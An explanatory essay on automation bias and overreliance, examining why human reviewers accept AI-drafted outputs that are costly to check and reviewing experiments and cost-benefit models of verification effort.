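# Why people accept AI outputs that are hard to check

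## Checking an AI's output and what makes it hard

When an AI system drafts a report, writes software or suggests a diagnosis, an organisation will usually ask a person to review the result before anyone acts on it. The reviewer then accepts, corrects or rejects the output. This arrangement assumes that reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, but decades of research on automation, mostly in aviation and industrial process control, give reasons to doubt that they do. People often accept a machine's output without checking it, even when they could. Much of the vocabulary for discussing whether they do this more when checking is harder comes from *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies.

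Suppose a purchasing manager wants to sign a three-year contract with a supplier and asks an AI for a short brief on the company. The brief gives the supplier's revenue last year as $412 million. An analyst can check that figure in a minute against the income statement in the company's annual filing. The brief also concludes that the supplier can repay a loan due in eighteen months without borrowing again. The AI drew this conclusion from five documents, none of which contains it: the annual filing, a later quarterly filing, the loan agreement, the transcript of a call in which the directors promised to buy back shares, and a press release about a new factory. To check it, the analyst has to find the right passage in each document, remember the amounts and dates while moving to the next, and work out whether together they support the conclusion.

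Both jobs are verification, or checking, which means establishing whether an output is correct by comparing it with evidence other than the output itself. Outside evidence is necessary because rereading the brief may reveal a contradiction, but it won't reveal a false revenue figure that seems plausible in context.

The two jobs differ in verification complexity, which is how much information a reviewer must find, hold in mind and combine. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, describe it as the number of steps in which the reviewer acquires, transforms, interprets or uses information. Checking the revenue figure takes little more than finding one piece of information and making a comparison. To check the loan conclusion, the reviewer must find at least five pieces of information, do some arithmetic, and judge how firmly the directors committed themselves to the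 buyback.

The number of steps is a crude measure of difficulty, because pieces of information can also affect one another. In an experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students prescribed drugs for invented patients. An easy case had six pieces of information (conditions, allergies, test results, requested drugs) and a hard one had seventeen, and any piece might interact with another to make a prescription dangerous. Six items form 15 pairs, while seventeen form 136. A competent student can dismiss most of those pairs quickly, but the amount to consider still grows faster than the list.

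Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory and attention. It tends to rise with verification complexity, but it can also change while the complexity stays the same. For example, an analyst can lower the load by writing the five amounts on paper, and a ringing telephone can raise it.

Checking an output also takes time and mental effort, and how much depends on the reviewer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) counts both time and effort. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) counts only time, as the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Minutes are easier to record, but counting only minutes treats ten minutes of scrolling as equal to ten minutes of cross-referencing, which takes more effort. Hondrich and Ruschemeier distinguish the system, the user and the context,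 and argue that the weakest of these limits the whole, so a clearly sourced brief does little for an exhausted analyst with a deadline in ten minutes.

### Number, effort and knowledge

Reviewing an AI's output can be hard because there are many items to check, because each item takes a lot of effort, or because the reviewer may lack the necessary knowledge.

Number is the easiest to underrate. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write investment memos of roughly a thousand words each and then split the memos into separate claims. The averages ran from 48 to 63 claims per memo. Many were of the revenue-figure kind, quick to settle and requiring little expertise. But small error rates add up. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a memo of *n* claims contains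 at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of claims are wrong, a memo with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Real errors cluster, so this calculation is only a guide, but the results for the memos were close to it. Official filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one contradicted claim. An analyst who wants a memo without errors has to check all 50 claims, even if each one is easy to look up.

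Some kinds of claim take more effort to check than others. The verification software that Luo and colleagues built checked a current figure by matching it against a filed number, a growth rate by recalculating it, and an explanation of why sales fell by consulting the text of the filings. A matching number confirms a claim only if the company, period, units and accounting basis also match. Claims that information is missing are harder to check. One memo on the retailer Home Depot described the growth of comparable sales as "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A reviewer who finds that line can refute the claim at once. If the claim had been true, confirming this single item would have meant reading everything, which takes patience more than financial training.

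A check that takes only a glance can still be difficult if the reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos for Luo and colleagues found places where the AI had treated operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in from its ordinary activities) as if it were free cash flow (what is left after spending on buildings and equipment). A reviewer who knows the difference sees the mistake in seconds, but one who doesn't will find the number in the filing and approve it. The check then makes things worse because it gives the reviewer a reason to feel sure.

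*One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up doctors' consultations, contrasts checking for a wrong dose, which a sceptic can do by looking at the transcript, with checking for a missing fact, which requires judging what the note should have contained.

Studies that vary "complexity" do not always vary the same thing. In the prescribing experiment, the hard cases had more drugs to prescribe (eight rather than three) and more patient details to check against each drug. The number of items and the work of combining them increased together, so the experiment could not have separated their effects.

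### Deference, overreliance and automation bias

Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI-drafted page of figures from three companies' filings. One checks the page against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the page, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst showed deference, which means accepting an output on the AI's word, without a check that could have shown it wrong. The two wrong figures in that analyst's page are escaped errors, meaning errors that remain in the output after review.

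Deference describes what the reviewer does, regardless of the outcome. If every figure had been right, the quick analyst would still have deferred, but would have saved 28 minutes without missing an error. A related term is "cognitive surrender", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes from the researchers Shaw and Nave. It means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgement, unlike giving a tool part of the work while keeping that judgement. Deference is broader because a reviewer may defer without having a judgement of their own to override.

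Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. The usual measure of overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept. Because overreliance is defined by the outcome, a person can overrely without deferring to the AI at all. For example, the analyst may spend an hour checking all five documents, misread a date in the loan agreement and approve a false conclusion.

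Automation bias is a proposed cause of over-reliance. The term refers to using an automated cue as a substitute for looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers use it loosely. For example, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely, which combines the cause with the result. Separating them is useful because a count of accepted errors doesn't by itself show how the reviewer came to accept them.

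Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. In the prescribing experiment, students used software that warned of dangerous prescriptions but sometimes failed. A student who prescribed a harmful drug when no warning appeared made an omission error, while one who withheld a safe drug because of a false alarm made a commission error. With the supplier brief, the manager makes a commission error by signing the contract because of a false conclusion about the loan. An omission error would occur if the loan agreement let the lender demand early repayment, the brief left this out, and the analyst never looked for it because nothing on the page prompted a check.

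### Checking less, accepting more, accepting more errors

People who say that reviewers "rely more" on AI when its outputs are hard to check could mean that reviewers check less, accept more outputs overall, or accept more wrong outputs. Each of these can be true without the others. The table uses invented figures for 100 conclusions like the one about the loan, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

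| | Conclusions checked | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy checks | 90 | 70 | 4 | 74% | 20% |
| Hard checks, less checking only | 50 | 70 | 4 | 74% | 20% |
| Hard checks, more acceptance only | 90 | 78 | 4 | 82% | 20% |
| Hard checks, more errors accepted only | 90 | 62 | 12 | 74% | 60% |

If reviewers only check less, they skip forty checks that would not have changed a decision. A rise in acceptance alone is an improvement, because reviewers stop rejecting conclusions that were right. The bottom row is the alarming one. Reviewers check and approve as often as before but have become worse at telling right from wrong, and this would not show up in a log of checks or in the acceptance rate. Their sensitivity has dropped, which is different from a higher decision threshold, where reviewers demand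 more evidence of error before rejecting anything.

To find out whether people check less, researchers have to record the checking. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) recorded time spent, clicks and pages visited in a recruitment task. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a further analysis of the prescribing experiment, used logs of whether students opened the reference page for the relevant drug and what share of task time they spent on such pages. These records are the most direct evidence available, but they can miss or misrepresent checking. Some students opened the page that would have exposed the error and still made it, so opening a page doesn't prove that a student checked properly. The share of task time spent on reference pages can fall even as the minutes spent there rise, because harder tasks take longer overall.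 The logs also don't record checks that experts make from their existing knowledge of a drug.

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect because it needs no answer key, so a company can compute it from the records of a system in daily use. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the measure to experiments on how people take advice from other people. But agreement with an AI does not show whether the agreement was warranted, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. For example, if an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 95% of the time but has an overreliance rate of 100%.

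To measure the overreliance rate, a researcher needs enough wrong outputs and needs to know which ones they are. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments with sequences of 30 problems. In two of the three settings, the AI was 71% accurate, which leaves about nine wrong answers per sequence. The analysis uses even fewer, because it includes only cases in which the participant's own first answer differed from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same restriction and computes acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. The restriction is sound because someone who had already made the same mistake unaided did not get it from the AI. But it requires people to answer before they see the AI's answer, and an analyst who is given a finished brief usually hasn't done that.

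If participants don't answer before seeing the AI's output, a comparison group without AI can serve a similar purpose, and it is nearly essential when the output is hard to check. The five documents that make the loan conclusion slow to verify also make it hard to reach without AI. Some analysts would get it wrong on their own, and without a comparison group, researchers would attribute all the errors to the AI.

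## The finding that one task is enough

Lyell and Coiera examined the published evidence and found automation bias, or over-reliance on automation, even in single-task settings, where a person has only the automated task to attend to. For years, most researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, had thought that people over-relied on automation only when other tasks competed for their attention. The finding suggests that the analyst may rely too much on the AI's output even with a free afternoon for the supplier brief and no other work.

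### The multitasking view

The older view rests largely on experiments with flight simulations. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers three jobs to do at once: keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick, managing a fuel supply by switching pumps, and watching gauges for engine trouble. An automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions, but the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed.

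Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some volunteers, the routine corrected the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The researchers called the poor monitoring complacency, a term that pilots and accident investigators already used for crews who stop watching a system that seems to be working.

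In a second experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh took away the joystick and the fuel pumps. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch were good at catching the failures, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. The gauges and the automation had not changed, so the competing tasks looked like the cause of the earlier misses.

Early research on automation bias also used simulated cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students handle several flight tasks. Some students had an automated aid, which occasionally failed to announce an event that the instruments showed correctly. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to 59%. This is good evidence that automation causes omission errors. But every student had several tasks, so the experiment could not show whether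 a student with one task would have made the same errors.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed such results to how people divide their attention. A pilot who neglects the joystick sees the target drift at once, but neglecting a gauge that the automation monitors usually has no visible consequence, so pilots shift their attention to the manual tasks. This habit grows stronger as long as the automation works, because nothing happens to correct it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

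Parasuraman and Manzey tied competing tasks specifically to complacency, which concerns monitoring. They made the looser claim that automation bias, which other researchers had treated as a mental shortcut in decision-making, also depends on attention. Since they described the two problems as overlapping, it was easy to assume that automation bias needs competing tasks too.

The 1993 experiments do not support that step, because they tested only an easy check. A volunteer could see at a glance whether a gauge's pointer was in its normal range. Removing the other tasks restored performance on that check. The experiments did not test what happens when a person has one task and the check is hard, as it is for the analyst with the loan conclusion.

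### The 2017 review

Lyell and Coiera searched nine databases covering medicine, engineering, psychology and business for papers from 1983 to 2015. They found 890 papers and kept 40, only six of which were about health care. This imbalance made it harder to compare health care with human factors research, as they had wanted to do, and any conclusions about medicine alone rest on very few studies.

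To qualify, a study had to evaluate people who made errors while doing a task with the help of automation. The participants also had to be able to verify whether the automation was correct and to do the task by hand. Someone who can't check a wrong output hasn't neglected a check by accepting it, and someone who can't do the task by hand may make errors because they don't know how to do the job. An analyst who has all five documents and can read a loan agreement would meet both conditions, but one who has only the AI's brief would not.

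Lyell and Coiera then grouped the studies by task. For each task, they noted its type, the type of automation and whether participants were multitasking, and rated its verification complexity. The rating allows comparison of jobs as different as watching an engine gauge and interpreting a medical scan.

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks. These tasks typically involved diagnosis (working out what a body of evidence shows) rather than monitoring (watching for a fault), and they had high verification complexity. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias appears to be associated with the cognitive load people experience when making decisions. If so, a second task and a difficult check are both ways to create that load.

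Mammogram reading is one such task. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty trained readers judged 60 cases, half of them with cancer, with the software's marks available, and another 19 readers judged the same cases without them. The set contained an unusually large share of cancers that the software had handled badly. Of the cancers the software had left unmarked, the unaided readers caught 46% and the aided readers 21%.

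The aided readers had no other task and could examine every X-ray themselves. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the two groups took part in separate studies and may have differed in skill. The result also doesn't mean that the software did harm overall, since the researchers had chosen cases on which it failed. *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, treats using such software as a trade-off between benefits to some patients and harm to others.

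Doctors reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, show a similar pattern. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, compared 30 trainee doctors' readings with and without a computer's interpretation. The doctors agreed with a wrong interpretation 67.7% of the time when they saw it, and reached the same wrong answer 34.6% of the time when they didn't. Seeing the wrong interpretations led the doctors to make commission errors, and again they had no other task.

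Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a study in which Goddard and colleagues (2014) gave general practitioners 20 invented prescribing cases. The doctors first chose a prescription on their own, then saw simulated computer advice that was sometimes wrong, and could change their minds. After seeing the advice, they switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. In that 5.2%, the doctors had already found the right answer without help. The figure understates how often wrong advice swayed doctors, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice was right.

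All three tasks are diagnostic in Lyell and Coiera's broad sense. If verification complexity matters in itself, it should also affect people who only monitor a system. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found that task complexity and the time already spent watching both affected people's chances of noticing a failure. Using a single failure is realistic for reliable automation, but each participant then supplies only one hit or miss.

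Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people missed more failures on more demanding displays. Monitoring also got worse as people came to trust the system more. These results suggest that complexity can matter outside diagnosis. They do not show how much of the difference between displays the automation caused, because a fault on a demanding display is harder to spot even for someone working without automation.

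### How much the review can establish

One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that automation bias occurs only with multitasking. The electrocardiogram study provides one, with a comparison that separates the computer's influence from the doctors' own mistakes. Lyell and Coiera's claim that automation bias increases with verification complexity needs much more support. It depends on a pattern across many studies, which also differ in ways other than how hard the checks were.

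The lack of comparison groups is the most serious problem, because people make more errors on hard tasks with or without automation. The trainee doctors agreed with the computer's wrong electrocardiogram interpretations 67.7% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 34.6% of the time without the computer, a difference of 33 percentage points. In the cockpit simulation, students missed 41% of events with the aid and 3% without it, a difference of 38 points. Without the unaided groups, the automation would appear to have caused more errors among the doctors than among the students.

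These studies differ too much for us to conclude from the subtraction which kind of task produces more automation bias, but the subtraction does show how raw error rates can mislead. Lyell and Coiera acknowledge that few of their 40 studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. They also found large discrepancies in how researchers reported automation bias.

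Another difficulty is that Lyell and Coiera selected studies in which people using automation made errors. This helps identify where automation bias can happen, but it is a poor way to estimate how often it does. If two of ten experiments with hard single tasks produced errors, a review that included only those two would correctly show that the problem exists, but not that it was uncommon. The same selection could distort a comparison between easy and hard tasks if researchers had run more experiments of one kind than of the other.

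The complexity ratings may be biased, because Lyell and Coiera assigned them after other researchers had published the results, and someone who knows that people did badly on a task may be readier to call it complex. A single rating can also hide whether a task requires effort or knowledge. Finding a tumour that the software did not mark requires searching the whole image, while judging a marked shadow requires expertise, and extra time might help only with the search.

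Diagnosis and high complexity also tended to occur together in the single-task studies. Diagnostic evidence is often ambiguous, so a careful person can look at all of it and still be unsure whether the aid is wrong. A diagnostic aid may also offer a complete answer that people can agree with, while an alarm only prompts them to look. Either the ambiguity or the complete answer could produce automation bias even if checking took little work.

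The boundary between monitoring and diagnosis is not always clear. Alberdi (2009) considers both monitoring and decision-making with alerting tools whose advice people are free to ignore. Mammogram software involves both, because it directs attention to a place on the image and the reader still has to decide what is there. To separate the effect of complexity from the effect of task type, an experimenter would have to keep the question and the AI's answer the same and change only the work needed to check the answer.

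Finally, Lyell and Coiera inferred cognitive load from the tasks, without a common measure of what participants experienced, such as a questionnaire about mental effort or a test of spare attention. A complex task can plausibly overload people, but they can also respond to it by doing less of it. An analyst who opens only one of the five documents before approving the loan conclusion may experience little load. In that case, high complexity would lead to deference without high load.

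The difference affects what an organisation should do. Lyell and Coiera suggest that efforts to reduce automation bias might focus on reducing cognitive load. That should help an analyst who tries to check the loan conclusion and loses track of the amounts, but it may do less for one who never intended to open the documents. Lyell and colleagues also tested the load explanation in their prescribing experiment and found no support for it, since neither more complex cases nor interruptions affected automation bias errors.

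### Verification demands in newer studies of AI

Most of the automation in the 2017 review predated today's AI systems. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 more recent studies, from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Twenty of the studies appeared in 2023 and 2024. The review included only quantitative experiments on automation bias or over-reliance. Romeo and Conti list the demands of verification among the factors that influence automation bias, along with professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the complexity of an AI's explanations.

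Romeo and Conti's review gives some evidence that the problem did not disappear with the older machines. It is weaker evidence about verification complexity, because they did not search for studies that varied it. They searched for studies of automation bias, over-reliance and cognitive bias in people working with AI. They also excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on how people use AI. They use automation bias and complacency interchangeably, so their review cannot show whether competing tasks affect the two differently.

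Romeo and Conti also restate the 2017 finding more strongly than Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that automation bias "appears to be associated" with cognitive load. Romeo and Conti describe cognitive overload as the most significant factor that keeps people from verifying adequately, and say that harder verification increases "the likelihood of undue trust in the system". The 40 studies do not establish that ranking. Accepting an unchecked output also doesn't require undue trust. The analyst may suspect that the loan conclusion is wrong and still approve it because checking would take all afternoon.

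Romeo and Conti report that increased verification effort reduces complacency about an AI's wrong recommendations, and they recommend explanations that encourage people to verify independently. Greater verification complexity could still lead people to check less, because Romeo and Conti mean the effort people actually make, whereas complexity determines how much effort a proper check would need. An analyst given five documents instead of one might work harder, or might decide that the check is not worth making.

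## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

The analyst's choice to work through all five documents or approve the loan conclusion unchecked depends partly on what checking would achieve. Suppose 5% of such conclusions are wrong, a one-hour check always finds the mistake, and catching it early saves ten hours of trouble later. Twenty checks take twenty hours and find one error on average, which saves ten hours, so the analyst would do better to accept all twenty conclusions unchecked. If each check took fifteen minutes, all twenty would take five hours and still save ten.

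The simplest rule is therefore to check an output when

chance of error × harm avoided > checking cost

The harm avoided by catching an error is the harm it would have caused later minus the effort of fixing it now, because the reviewer still has to correct it.

Lijo gave one of Anthropic's Claude models a reviewing task that fits this rule. The model received briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 600. Looking up all nine lines took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error. When the stated error rate was 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups. At 5%, just over half covered every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did.

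An AI produced this result by doing the arithmetic in its instructions, so the result isn't evidence about people. It does show a gap in the rule, which treats a check as all or nothing. In a separate test, a single lookup caught about a third of the errors. A reviewer who can stop partway also has to decide how long to look.

### How long to look

Lijo answers this with a model that treats checking as a search. It has four quantities:

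- *q* is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- *k* is the mean time, in minutes, that it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- *c* is the time an escaped error costs later, which is more than *R*.

Harder verification raises *k*. The rest of the model comes from search theory, which Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. A lookout who scans steadily, with no idea where the target is, has the same chance of spotting it in each minute that it remains unseen. If errors behave like this, the chance of finding one within *V* minutes is

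1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

A reviewer finds 63% of errors in *k* minutes and 86% in twice that time, but never quite reaches 100%.

Each extra minute of checking costs a minute. Its benefit is the chance that an error is present and still unfound, times the 1/*k* chance of finding it in that minute, times the *c* − *R* minutes saved. At the start, the chance that an error is present is *q*, so the first minute brings back about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes. If that is less than one, checking isn't worth starting. The error rate at which it becomes worthwhile is

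*q*\* = *k* / (*c* − *R*)

When *q* is above this threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute brings back only one minute. The chance that an error is present and unfound shrinks as *q* × e^(−*V*/*k*), and checking stops paying when it reaches *q*\*. Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*\*)

Any errors not found by that point escape, so the escaped-error rate is *q*\*. Below the threshold, the reviewer checks nothing and every error escapes, so the rate is *q*. In both cases, the rate equals min(*q*, *q*\*).

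Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The table shows the best policy as errors get harder to find.

| Mean time to find an error (*k*) | Threshold (*q*\*) | Time spent checking | Outputs that escape with an error | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.85% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% | 17% |
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 10.8 minutes | 1.7% | 34% |
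| 20 minutes | 3.4% | 7.8 minutes | 3.4% | 68% |
| 50 minutes | 8.5% | none | 5% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the first minute of checking saves only 0.59 minutes. A conscientious reviewer who still spent nine minutes on each output would find 16% of the errors, and the average total time lost per output, including the later harm, would rise from 30 minutes to 34.

The reviewer in this table knows the AI's exact error rate, has no bias toward the AI and counts every minute of later harm. They still accept 17% of wrong outputs when errors are easy to find and all of them when errors are hard to find. So if people in an experiment accept more errors when checking is harder, that alone doesn't show they are biased.

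As a check gets harder, an analyst should at first spend longer on it, then give up when it becomes much harder. Between the top two rows, checking time rises and the overreliance rate doubles, so a researcher who recorded only checking time would think reviewers had become more diligent.

The difficulty of a check matters only in relation to the stakes. If each missed error meant losing 6,000 minutes, the reviewer in the bottom row should check for about an hour and a half, and only 0.83% of outputs would get through with an error.

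A more accurate AI can reduce checking time without reducing the number of errors that escape. Suppose *k* is 5 minutes and a better model cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%. The best checking time falls from 16 minutes to 9, but the escaped-error rate stays at 0.85% because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time. The overreliance rate rises from 4% to 17% because the AI makes fewer errors but the same number escape. An organisation that tracked only the overreliance rate would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become careless.

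### A bias or a sensible economy

Researchers disagree about whether deference is a flaw in people's thinking or a reasonable way to save effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that it is a strategic choice. Earlier explanations appealed to anchoring, in which an initial answer pulls later judgements towards it, and to a general dislike of mental effort. If either made overreliance inevitable, people would overrely everywhere. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people rarely send their boss a suggested automatic reply to an important email, where the stakes are high, and that they correct a virtual assistant when it makes the easily spotted mistake of misunderstanding them.

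People can even have good reason to defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one incurs a penalty. The person does better by accepting if

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort / (reward + penalty)

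Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 10, and solving the problem alone takes effort worth 2 points. Someone who is right 85% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, because the AI's extra mistakes lose 1 point on average and accepting its answer saves 2 points of effort. Holstein and colleagues still call this overreliance, but they blame the incentives, since the person is fully informed and reasons correctly. Their model leaves out checking the AI's answer without redoing the task, so it fits best when checking takes about as much work as starting again, which is often true of hard checks.

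The argument that people defer out of bias is strongest when deferring saves them no effort. The general practitioners who saw simulated prescribing advice had already worked out their own answers, so deferring could not spare them that work, yet they sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one. One could still call their deference sensible because the advice was useful evidence, since it corrected them more than twice as often as it misled them. But that is a reason to trust the advice, and it has nothing to do with the effort of checking it.

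A reviewer can sensibly skip a check only if the error rate is below the threshold, but people seldom know the error rate, and the reliable way to learn it is to check. Lijo calculates that, with a threshold of 0.85%, a reviewer would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that checking was unnecessary. Someone who stops after twenty good drafts may be right, but doesn't have enough evidence to be that confident.

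The economic explanation can also become too flexible to test. If a reviewer skips an easy check, a researcher can always suppose that the reviewer found the effort unusually unpleasant or didn't care much about the result. Lijo gives the example of an experiment with management consultants, in which the researchers deliberately chose a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have judged its faults correctly but seen little reason to work hard when a wrong answer harmed no client. Lijo notes that the published data cannot separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by changing the stakes or telling people the AI's error rate.

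The choice of test cases creates the opposite risk, of mistaking a sensible habit for a bias. The mammogram readers who had software may have searched the areas it left unmarked less thoroughly, which would be a reasonable use of time if the software rarely missed a cancer. But the researchers had picked many cases in which it missed one.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since people could save effort by using a mental shortcut that works well on most days but fails when the stakes or the error rate change. Anyone designing a review task needs to know whether reviewers respond to those changes. If they do, making checks easier or raising rewards should help. But if a reviewer skips a check that takes seconds and could prevent a disaster, the effort of checking doesn't explain why.

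### When someone else pays for the error

So far, the reviewer has counted the full loss from an escaped error. In practice, much of that loss falls on a colleague, a client or a patient. Suppose the analyst would bear only 60 of the 600 minutes, still has to make any repairs, and faces the easy check with a *k* of 5. The analyst's own threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. Only 5% of outputs are wrong, so the analyst stops checking. On average, the analyst loses 3 minutes per output and everyone else loses 27. Checking for 9 minutes, the best length overall, would have reduced the total from 30 minutes to about 14.

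If the analyst's share of the harm from an error amounts to less than the 10 minutes a repair takes, finding the error leaves the analyst worse off. The analyst would then prefer not to know about it, even if checking took no time.

Harder checks make this conflict worse. Before checking is worthwhile for a reviewer who makes the repairs, the reviewer must bear at least this fraction of the later cost:

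(*R* + *k*/*q*) / *c*

In the example, the fraction is 18% when *k* is 5 minutes and 68% when it is 20. A reviewer who bears half the cost will therefore check the easier outputs and skip the harder ones, even though the organisation would gain from checking both. When *k* is 50, the fraction exceeds 100%, so checking isn't worthwhile even for the organisation.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes the division between worker and institution in its model. Lijo starts with a draft the AI has already written, but the worker in this model can do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking.

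In Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Getting the task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort. If a worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors and the task takes 2 units of effort, delegating without a check saves the worker those 2 units but loses 1.4 through the AI's lower accuracy, a net gain of 0.6. The institution saves 0.6 units and loses 2.6, a net loss of 2. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, because the worker understands the AI's accuracy perfectly and makes the choice that is personally best.

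A small difference between workers can produce a large difference in behaviour. The same worker does the whole task by hand if it takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, but delegates everything and checks nothing if it takes slightly more. The jump becomes gradual when Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, but the conflict with the institution remains. A tight time limit can also lead workers to delegate without checking, because it leaves too little time to do the task by hand.

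In this model, a more accurate AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose the task takes the worker 1 unit of effort and the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. The worker's loss in accuracy from delegating without a check falls from 1.4 units to 0.7, which is now less than the effort of doing the task, so the worker switches from manual work to unchecked delegation. The institution saves 0.3 units of effort but loses 1.3 through the extra mistakes. In Lijo's model, greater accuracy never increases the errors that escape a calibrated reviewer, because the AI always writes the draft. An organisation that is replacing human work with AI work therefore can't rely on that result.

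Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the quantities in their model from records, using one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when using AI. The AI alone did so in 14. Using the AI cut the clinician's time by about a third, but their model implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. They offer the example as an illustration, and the two-case difference between working alone and using AI could easily be chance.

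Decisions can get worse even without a separate institution. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who sees an AI's advice and then chooses how much more information to gather before acting, weighing the value of a better decision against the cost of the information. They judge only the decision, because others often can't see the effort behind it.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a treatment that helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms those with a condition that rules it out. Without AI, the doctor would gather diagnostic information. AI advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip this step, even though the information would have improved the decision. The doctor saves effort, but patients do worse on average. They prove that this can happen when there are three or more possible states of the world, but not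 when there are only two, such as a company being able or unable to repay its loan. Both results assume that the person interprets the advice correctly.

### What the formulas depend on

Lijo's formulas assume that each minute of checking is equally likely to reveal an error that is still hidden. This is often untrue of real checks. An experienced analyst looks first where mistakes are common, and so finds more in the early minutes than in the later ones. With the loan agreement, the analyst may have to read for half an hour before any error is visible. When Lijo tried both kinds of detection curve, the logarithmic formula for checking time failed, and the escaped-error rate no longer stayed constant as the AI improved.

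The effect of difficulty holds more generally. If a harder check lengthens every stage of the search by the same factor, each increase in detection takes more time but prevents the same harm as before. The best policy therefore never catches a larger share of the errors than it would with an easier check, however detection varies with time spent.

Some checks can be finished. Once an analyst has compared a revenue figure with the right line of the filing, there is nothing left to search. In Lijo's test, nine lookups exposed every planted error, so none escaped from a fully checked brief. The simple rule describes such checks better than the search model does, and errors escape mainly from outputs the reviewer skipped or checked only in part.

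Lijo also assumes that the reviewer fixes the checking time in advance and reads to the end. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, the escaped-error rate in the easy example is slightly higher with a more accurate AI. It is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are.

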